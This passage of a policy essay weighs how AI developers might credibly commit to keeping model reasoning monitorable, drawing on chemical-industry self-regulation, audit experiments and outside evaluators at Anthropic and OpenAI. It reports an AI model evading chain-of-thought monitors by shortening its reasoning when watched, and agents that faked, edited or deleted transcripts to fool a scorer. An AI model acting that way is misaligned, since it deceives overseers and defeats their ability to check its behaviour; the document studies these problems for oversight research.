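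Others have proposed what companies should publish about legible reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for regular reports on architecture and monitorability, checked by third parties, and a written policy on risky designs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a position paper from a machine learning conference, proposes four indicators: whether the chain of thought reads naturally, whether it reflects the real basis of the answer, how much a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor. The paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four in its disclosures.

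The AI Futures Project makes the most far-reaching proposal. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the project's *Plan A*, a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which each country could see all of the other's AI research. If one side disliked something it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it, so neither would have to foresee every dangerous design. The agreement would also require openness that no AI company has come close to accepting.

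Cotra acknowledges that publishing evidence does not stop anyone from building an unmonitorable model. She expects that the world will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced on every developer and across borders. She disagrees with the supporters of law mostly about what has to happen first.

The main weakness of her plan is that it may take too long. Mowshowitz thinks that if rising capability alone explains Astra's decline, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to survive another year without active efforts to improve it. A careful scientific program could easily take longer than that. He also notes that the training text for new models may now include many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. If models learn from these descriptions how to avoid detection, publishing more of them would make the problem worse, though nobody has established that this happened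 with Astra.

### Oversight by any effective means

OpenAI's own research supports the most pessimistic view of legibility, since Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to get harder with scale. They admit that the two abilities they measured, reasoning without text and controlling the text, are imperfect proxies for monitorability. OpenAI's March 2026 study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, was more hopeful, but Astra weakened that reassurance six months later.

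The loss may also be greatest where monitoring matters most. Korbak reported that when Astra knows it is being monitored, it can evade a monitor that reads only the chain of thought by shortening its reasoning disproportionately, though monitors that also see its actions still work reliably. According to Henry, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it on a small scale.

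If legibility is going to fade anyway, a promise to preserve it may bind careful companies to a method that is losing its value. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes that companies instead promise to use a model internally only if a monitor, with whatever tools the company has, can catch it committing serious sabotage. He addresses people on both sides, arguing that anyone who believes better tools will make latent reasoning safe should be willing to demonstrate it in a test. Henry also favors monitoring the written reasoning, but wants researchers to examine a model's internal computations as well, because a model that behaves differently when watched cannot evade that examination as easily.

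The tools are not ready, however. In a December 2025 passage that Henry quotes, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". When METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. For now, a company that promised effective oversight by any means would still have to rely heavily on the model's chain of thought and actions. Hubinger's promise would differ from a promise of legibility only when a company claimed to have found a substitute for legible reasoning.

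There is also some evidence that training can restore legibility. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose a model's answers are as likely to be harmful as harmless. An observer who has not read the reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about which kind an answer will be. If reading the reasoning always lets the observer predict this with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to fool a particular monitor.

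Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor by compressing their reasoning, training against a monitor or training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three, which is a reason to doubt that decline is inevitable. It is weaker evidence about a model like Astra, whose developer still does not fully understand why its monitorability fell.

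### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six questions, and each view depends on particular answers to them.

| Question | Common interest | Law | Evidence first | Any effective oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do promises need penalties? | No, if each firm trusts the others | Yes | Eventually, once there are standards | Only if firms would otherwise ignore failed tests |
| Can verifiers be independent? | Enough to reassure rivals | Yes, with legal powers | Only partly, so readers must see the evidence | Yes, and skilled enough to test new methods |
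| Do firms share a reputation? | Yes | No, or too weakly to matter | Either answer will do | Either answer will do |
| Must law threaten? | No | Yes | Later | Either answer will do |
| What does legibility cost? | Less than it is worth to the firm | Enough to tempt firms to cheat | Nobody knows yet | More as models improve |
| Can anyone define a breach? | Well enough for rivals to recognize one | Precisely enough to punish | Not yet | Yes, as a failure of oversight |

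The questions about penalties and cost are closely linked. Suppose two developers each gain 3 points if both keep their models legible and nothing if both stop. If only one stops, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The one that stops wins customers with a cheaper model but can no longer see what its agents are doing. Each developer does best to keep its promise as long as the other does, so reassurance that the other will is enough. Now suppose a better latent design raises the payoff for stopping alone from 2 points to 4. Each developer then does better by stopping, whatever the other does, and both end up with nothing. A penalty of more than 1 point for stopping would make it better to keep the promise, and each would get 3 points.

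In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo similarly argue that the size of the monitorability tax relative to the benefit to society determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or domestic law or an international agreement is necessary. They also recommend research on monitoring new architectures in case the effort to preserve existing ones fails.

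Doubts about verifiers affect every view that relies on outside checks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI systems. He writes that the rules' check on employment misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also cannot remove an evaluator's worry that it will lose access next time if it writes a harsh report. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that readers need not rely on the evaluator's judgment. That helps with biased conclusions, but readers cannot judge evidence that a company never let the evaluator see.

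Developers would share a reputation only if outsiders blamed all of them when one failed. In the dispute over Astra, critics mostly singled out OpenAI, and Mowshowitz wrote that trust in the company had never been lower. Blaming one company can also discipline it, but only if outsiders can tell what it has done. In this case, they were arguing over an anonymous report and a ratio to GPT-4.

A breach is easiest to define for a promise about architecture, because Sheffield and colleagues offer a figure that a company could promise not to exceed. That limit would not prevent the losses that come from greater capability. A company that promised never to reward the reasoning text in training would break that promise by using Bakker and Anwar's method, which rewards the text but is meant to make models easier to monitor.

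## Whether programs without penalties change behaviour

King's case for penalties draws heavily on Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's program, which expelled no one who fell short. Several groups of economists have since compared its members with other chemical firms and found no sign that the early program reduced pollution, and some signs that members did worse than outsiders. Yet two of these economists found that the program prevented accidents during the same years.

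### Responsible Care in its early years

Chemical makers adopted the program five years after the Bhopal disaster. The share of people with a favorable view of the industry was falling, from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the program a condition of membership. The program's six codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbors. King and Lenox point out that all six set standards for what firms did, not for what they achieved.

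Official policy allowed the association to revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the program, but by its own account it never did. For several years it set no deadline for members to comply. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant, hired to add up the results for the whole membership, knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and it began telling a committee which firms were lagging. Board members and staff then urged those firms to do more, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure.

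Outside checks were weak too. From the mid-1990s, a member could invite a team, made up mostly of industry managers, to confirm that it had the required procedures. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it. In 1992 an activist group, the Public Interest Research Group, ran a cruder test by phoning 192 member plants with nine questions about policies the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and 17 percent of those answered every question, or about 19 plants. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

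A program like this could still work. Chief executives can embarrass a lagging colleague in a closed meeting, and the association held thousands of meetings a year. Managers may come to see pollution differently once their firm has signed a code, and firms can copy methods that reduce both costs and waste. King and Lenox wanted to know whether these influences were stronger than the temptation to join for appearances.

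### Members compared with similar firms

Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions, and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants. The other chemical firms in the database served as the comparison group.

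King and Lenox could not simply add up pounds of emissions, because the database covers both chemical weapons and food coloring. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers an emergency report under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Then, for each narrow line of business in each year, they estimated the emissions one would expect from a plant with a given number of employees:

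expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, put on a common scale. A positive score meant the plant was dirtier than others of its size and type. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more. A firm therefore did not score badly just because it was large or made something dirty to produce.

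The firms that joined were larger, better known and more specialized in chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than similar firms and more often worked in dirty lines of business. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but so would a desire to learn from peers, since firms with poor records have the most to learn. The mix of members stayed about the same over the next six years, with no rush of dirty firms joining or clean firms leaving to protect their reputations.

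After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. However, that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it was likely to miss a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than nonmembers.

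King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. Nonmembers' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have led nonmembers to improve more than members by drawing critics' attention to firms outside it. In that case, comparing the two groups would understate the program's effect, though that effect would have come more from the critics than from the program's codes.

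### Correcting for the choice to join

Firms chose whether to join, which can distort a comparison of members with non-members. The program would look worse than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, and better if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. They measured each plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

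They use instrumental variables, which are facts that affect whether a firm joins but affect the outcome only through membership. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The company has now paid for part of what the program requires, so joining becomes cheaper, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not affect the Louisiana plant in any other way, so if pollution in Louisiana then changes, membership is the likely reason. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts of this kind about a firm's other plants, along with whether the firm had belonged to the association before the program existed and whether it had been a member the year before.

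In a simple comparison, members looked much dirtier than non-members. The correction removed most of that gap, which suggests that firms with stubborn pollution problems were indeed the ones joining, but it did not reveal any benefit from membership. The main estimate was a small increase in pollution that could have been chance, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent rise.

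When the analysis let the effect differ from period to period, members' pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable nonmembers. The average plant was cutting its pollution per employee by about 6 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled a year or more of progress. But the increase appeared only in some periods and was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Other researchers cite the version of the paper published in 2013 for a firmer conclusion. Li and colleagues, for example, summarize it as finding that joining led to worse environmental performance.

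One of the instruments, whether a firm was a member the year before, is open to doubt. A firm that joined last year to hide a pollution problem probably still has the problem, so the instrument may carry the same bias it is supposed to remove. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also ran the analysis without it, and the estimates barely changed.

Self-reporting is harder to deal with. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully. If a plant has always reported fully, comparing its reports over time removes the effect of that habit. But if joining taught a plant to measure more carefully, its reported pollution would rise even if its actual emissions did not change. This could account for an apparent increase of 7 to 9 percent, and it could hide a modest real reduction. There is therefore good evidence that the early program did not cut pollution by a large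 amount, but only weak evidence that it made pollution worse.

Members may still have got what they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the program began.

### Fewer accidents under the same rules

The best evidence in the program's favor concerns safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital, which companies must report by law and would find hard to conceal. Member plants had more of these accidents than nonmembers did. But after correcting for the choice to join, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent.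 Matching members with similar nonmembers gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants each year.

The smaller estimate is easier to believe, because the larger one implies that without the program, member plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the nonmembers' rate. The database contained only 304 accidents, the larger estimate met only the lenient standard of significance, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Even so, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that the smaller reduction would avert losses of $180 million a year.

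Firms faced no threat of expulsion for either accidents or pollution, so the lack of penalties cannot by itself explain why the program failed on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, attribute the difference to the costs and benefits of each goal to a firm. A firm that prevents accidents saves on liability and insurance. It can make progress through management attention, which the program encouraged by having chief executives sign reports and plants audit themselves, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process. Several of the chemicals in the federal database were not regulated, so a firm that reduced them might gain nothing.

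This explanation came after the results, and nobody has tested it directly. The safety gains also may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents, perhaps because other firms had caught up. But the explanation fits both findings, and it suggests that a program without penalties can get firms to take profitable steps that their managers have neglected.

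A promise to monitor existing reasoning, or to check that graders cannot see it, resembles the safety code. A developer that reads its models' reasoning protects itself from its own agents, and doing so mostly takes staff time and computing power. A promise to turn down a more efficient architecture resembles the pollution code, because the firm gives up something valuable and shares the benefit with everyone else. If the chemical industry is a guide, developers who face no threat of punishment will tend to keep the promise to monitor and break the promise about architecture.

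### What outside certification added

By 2002 the association itself thought the program needed changing. Legal requirements had grown, and only 25 percent of the program still went beyond them, down from 87 percent in 1988, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. The association decided to make members hire independent auditors. Certification became compulsory in 2005, every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007, and each must renew its certificate every three years.

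Two evaluations found little change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with nonmembers before and after the new rule. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. These results offer little support for the claim that the program achieved its promise. In an essay for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that makes this claim and credits his research with helping.

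Pollution did not fall, possibly because the auditors were not measuring it. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, explains that a certificate confirms that a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not that it emits less. The draft also contains hints of a relative fall in members' emissions in 2009 and 2010, so a slow effect is possible.

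Responsible Care is still running. According to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, more than 150 companies took part in 2023, and their injury rates and some of their emissions fell. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the program contributed to these declines.

These evaluations also help narrow down what went wrong in Responsible Care's early years, when it had no penalties, numerical targets or compulsory inspections. Adding inspections made no clear difference, so the lack of penalties or targets probably mattered more. Those two are hard to separate, because an association that has set no limit on pollution has no grounds for punishing a member that pollutes. OpenAI's promise not to let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit has the same defect, because it doesn't state the limit.

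### Associations that did expel members

Weak programs of this type also exist outside the chemical industry. Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary environmental program for ski areas, relied on participants to monitor themselves. Li and colleagues cite a 2006 evaluation that found no evidence that participating ski areas performed better than others.

The chemical distributors, who store and deliver what the manufacturers make, were stricter. Nash reports that their association launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies the next year for failing to hand in a self-assessment on time. All of them later complied and rejoined. The association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their written policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more after 1998 for refusing an on-site inspection. By April 2000 inspectors had completed more than 120 visits and told three companies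 to correct their systems and pay for another inspection.

Distributors accepted this because their business depended on it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the firms that handled their products. Nash reports a study of 16 mid-sized manufacturers, some of which thought the program had changed little inside their own plants. But all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that failed to meet their criteria. Unless the trade agreed on a single audit, a distributor faced a separate one from each of its suppliers. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners.

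This is good evidence that an association can make its members submit to inspection, but Nash knew of no study that had measured the distributors' environmental results, so it doesn't show that inspection prevented spills. The association expelled firms only for refusing to take part, not for poor performance. It also kept the names of the expelled firms secret, so the public could not avoid them.

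Canada's chemical association, which invented Responsible Care, shows why associations hesitate to expel members. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, report that the association introduced outside verification in 1994 and asked one member to leave for neglecting the required contact with the public. It did not automatically expel companies that broke the law, even though one member received the largest penalty ever imposed under federal environmental law. Program officials acknowledged that keeping an offender damages the program's credibility, but expelling one means losing influence over a company whose next accident will still hurt the whole industry's reputation. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues caution that government programs and legal targets contributed to the fall,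 and their study had no comparison group.

Expulsion also hurts a firm only if members receive something that outsiders do not. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* considers two reasons firms might stay in such a program: to get benefits reserved for members, or to sustain an institution that helps the whole industry. A firm that stays for the industry's sake loses little if it is expelled, because it will still benefit from the other members' good reputation.

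### Penalties open to an AI industry body

A penalty deters a company when

chance of discovery × size of penalty > gain from breaking the promise

If a latent design would earn a developer an extra $500 million and outsiders have a one in five chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the developer. AI developers could try to create such a penalty in several ways.

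| Penalty | Is it in place for legible reasoning? | Would it outweigh a market advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from an association | No, since members have no firm rule to break | Not unless customers or suppliers insist on membership |
| Publicity | Yes, informally | Perhaps a small advantage, if outsiders learn of the breach |
| Loss of shared information | No | Unlikely for a leading developer |
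| Contractual damages | No public agreement provides for them | Yes, if they are large and a breach is provable |

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to expel a developer, but its advice is loose enough that a member could adopt a latent design and still claim to comply. Even with a firm rule, an expelled developer would keep its models and customers, and the Forum would face the Canadian dilemma. Expulsion would matter far more if banks, hospitals or cloud companies refused to buy from developers outside the group, as chemical makers refused to deal with some distributors. These buyers would need their own reason to refuse, such as liability for what an agent does on their systems.

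Publicity is the only penalty developers have faced over legible reasoning. OpenAI released Astra two days after critics attacked its reported design, but this was a weak test of publicity because several of those critics had by then accepted the company's explanation. Publicity also depends on information. King and Lenox could study chemical firms because federal law required plants to report their emissions, and they doubted that similar research was possible in many other industries. Outsiders have no comparable record of how AI models are built, so a developer could change its architecture without hurting its reputation until somebody leaked the news.

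Cutting off a company's access to shared information would work as a penalty only if members shared something valuable. The obstacles to private exchange that Cotra describes may leave an industry body with little to withhold. Losing access would also hurt a leading developer less than a weaker one. If the information concerned safety, withholding it would make a careless company more dangerous to everyone, including the companies punishing it.

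The remaining penalty is financial. Developers could sign a contract that makes each of them liable for a fixed sum if it trains a model beyond an agreed opaque serial depth, and they could deposit the sum with a neutral party in advance. No other penalty in the table could match a large commercial advantage by itself. Such a contract might break antitrust law, so the developers could ask the authorities beforehand. Canada's chemical association twice asked the competition regulator for its opinion of Responsible Care and twice received a favorable answer, though that program had much milder penalties. The developers would also need to agree while none of them knows which will find a profitable latent design first, because a developer that already has one would have little reason to sign.

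## Whether outside verification makes promises hold

No penalty can enforce a promise unless somebody discovers the breach. Many industries leave that job to outside auditors, and usually the firm under audit chooses the auditor and pays the bill. An auditor who reports a problem may lose the client, while one with a reputation for leniency may attract more, even if nobody ever offers a bribe. A false report pays when

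chance that honesty loses the client × value of future work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a client is worth $200,000 in future fees and has a 50% chance of dropping its auditor for being strict. Honesty then costs the auditor $100,000 on average. If one false report in fifty is discovered, getting caught would have to cost the auditor more than $5 million to keep it honest. If someone re-checks one report in five and always spots a false one, that threshold falls to $500,000. A rule that stops the client from choosing its auditor removes this temptation.

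### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested changes of this kind in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and sends a report to the state regulator, which can close a plant or have its electricity cut off. Auditors could lose their license for a false report, but the plants chose and paid them.

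The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Auditors were randomly assigned to the selected plants and paid a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

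The economists had measurements repeated at plants under the old rules too, to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but 59 percent actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so bad equipment or a few dishonest firms are unlikely to explain the false reports.

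Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by a moderate amount, 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action.

This is the strongest evidence in any industry that an auditor's incentives affect what it reports and what the audited firm then does. However, the experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the common pool or the re-checks. The plants also had a regulator to fear, and truthful reports change behavior only if someone acts on them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes an experiment in which the regulator inspected randomly chosen plants more often. The extra inspections found more violations but did little to reduce average pollution, because the regulator mostly reserved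 its heavy penalties for extreme cases.

Evidence from bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

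### Auditors who find more, and seals that mean less

The makeup of an audit team affects its findings, as does who pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed almost 17,000 audits that checked factories supplying international brands for problems such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when it was all male.

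These findings come from comparisons rather than experiments, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. Nobody went back to count the violations that auditors missed, either. Still, the result for repeat visits suggests that familiarity makes auditors less strict. This matters for AI because an outsider needs months inside a company to learn how its training works, and comes to know its employees as colleagues in that time.

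A weak certificate can be worse than none. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged them for certification. Edelman (2011), *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, used automated tests for spyware and junk email to compare certified sites with others. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, since dubious sites need a seal more and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau had stricter entry rules, and its sites did not show this pattern. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual re-checks it had promised.

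ISO 14001 has a better record. It is an international standard for how organizations manage their environmental effects, and an accredited outside auditor has to certify that an organization meets it. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared thousands of American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their toxic emissions faster than uncertified ones, after accounting for facilities' choice of whether to join. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel, 2006) found that the standard attracted facilities that were already cleaner than average and that they improved further after joining, the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe. Not every study agrees. Barla (2007), for instance, found that certified paper mills in Quebec did not reduce the suspended solids in their waste water.

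ISO 14001 seems to have worked even though firms pick and pay their own auditors. One likely reason is that customers cared about the result. Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified, so a supplier without a certificate could lose business. King, in the essay for the Tuck School of Business, notes that some programs let buyers monitor their long-term suppliers' improvement. Another reason may be that accreditation bodies check the certifiers, a little like the re-checks in Gujarat. Neither condition guarantees success, since Responsible Care's later certification, which also examined management systems, had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

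AI companies have begun to collect certificates of this type. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. A certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reviewing risky changes, but would not normally check how many times a model's layers loop or what a grader received during training.

### Four tests and two kinds of record

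The evidence points to four tests for any verifier: who chooses it, who pays it, what it may see and what it may publish. Who chooses and pays the verifier determines whether it has something to lose by being strict. A verifier that sees only paperwork can't check whether the paperwork matches what the company does. Publication determines whether anyone else can act on the findings. In Gujarat the audits went to a regulator, while a chemical company in the early Responsible Care program owned its reviewers' report and could keep it private.

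A verifier of legible reasoning would need access to two kinds of record. To check for a change in architecture, it would need the model's code or configuration, which shows how many layers the model has and how often data passes through them. Opaque serial depth can be calculated from those numbers. Test results are a poor substitute, because a monitor may do worse on a new model for several reasons, as the argument over Astra showed.

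To check whether training rewards certain reasoning text, a verifier would need to see exactly what the graders received. Random samples of those inputs, like the ones Redwood suggested to Anthropic, would be enough. The fault in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training affected 1.5 percent of episodes. A sample of 100 grader inputs would miss a fault that common about 22 percent of the time (0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22), and a sample of 300 would miss it about 1 percent of the time. Anyone without the grader inputs would have to infer the fault from changes in the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's investigation showed that this is hard when the training pressure is weak.

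### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would, among other things, check the company's safety commitments and assess its training pipelines as well as finished models. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October, with the nonprofit METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine that material and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

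Anthropic chose METR, so the arrangement fails the test that someone other than the company should pick the verifier. It does much better on financial independence. According to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic pays METR nothing, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. METR's funding comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic does supply laptops, office space and free use of its models.

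An unpaid verifier can still worry about losing access, as Bak-Coleman pointed out, so future access replaces future fees in the inequality for auditors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges also points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Anthropic likens the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority.

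The early results are better than Gyges expected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's conclusion. So METR was willing to publish a disagreement, though a fairly mild one.

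The access appears deep. Six METR staff have internal tools and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It is less clear how much a small team can cover. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the main assessment so far, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, or about six months of work by one person. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

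Publication is the weakest point. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in categories the two agreed in advance. The journalist Сизов (2026) lists three examples in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*: customer data, communications with lawyers, and information about model architectures. METR may tell the public that Anthropic has removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified, but it may not reveal what was removed.

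Anthropic can remove details about architecture, which suggests that it expects METR to learn them. METR could therefore probably see a switch to recurrent depth or latent reasoning, but it might not be able to describe the switch to anyone else. Anthropic could remove a sentence such as "the new model loops its layers eight times." METR could presumably still publish a general conclusion that the model had become harder to monitor, and add that it could not explain why.

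If METR's access to training pipelines is as broad as Amodei promised, METR should also be able to detect a grader that sees the reasoning text. The list of examples does not cover such a fault, so METR would have a better chance of publishing it. But someone on the team would have to look for it, and METR's two November reports covered how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not how Anthropic's models reason.

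The November work also shows how much redactions can remove. Anthropic had wider redaction rights over these reports than the October terms describe, since it could remove any information that was not already public. METR discloses in the opening note to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

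The business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report on November 27, and the company refused. In the letter of refusal, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and describes this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argues that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence, but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in private. That seems right, since in Gujarat a regulator could read the audits and send engineers to re-check them without anyone having to publish a plant's trade secrets. Anthropic has not named anyone who could check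 METR's work in this way.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but considers the result a retreat from Altman's pledge because each assessor gets only the access its project requires. Transluce agrees about the access, and cautions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

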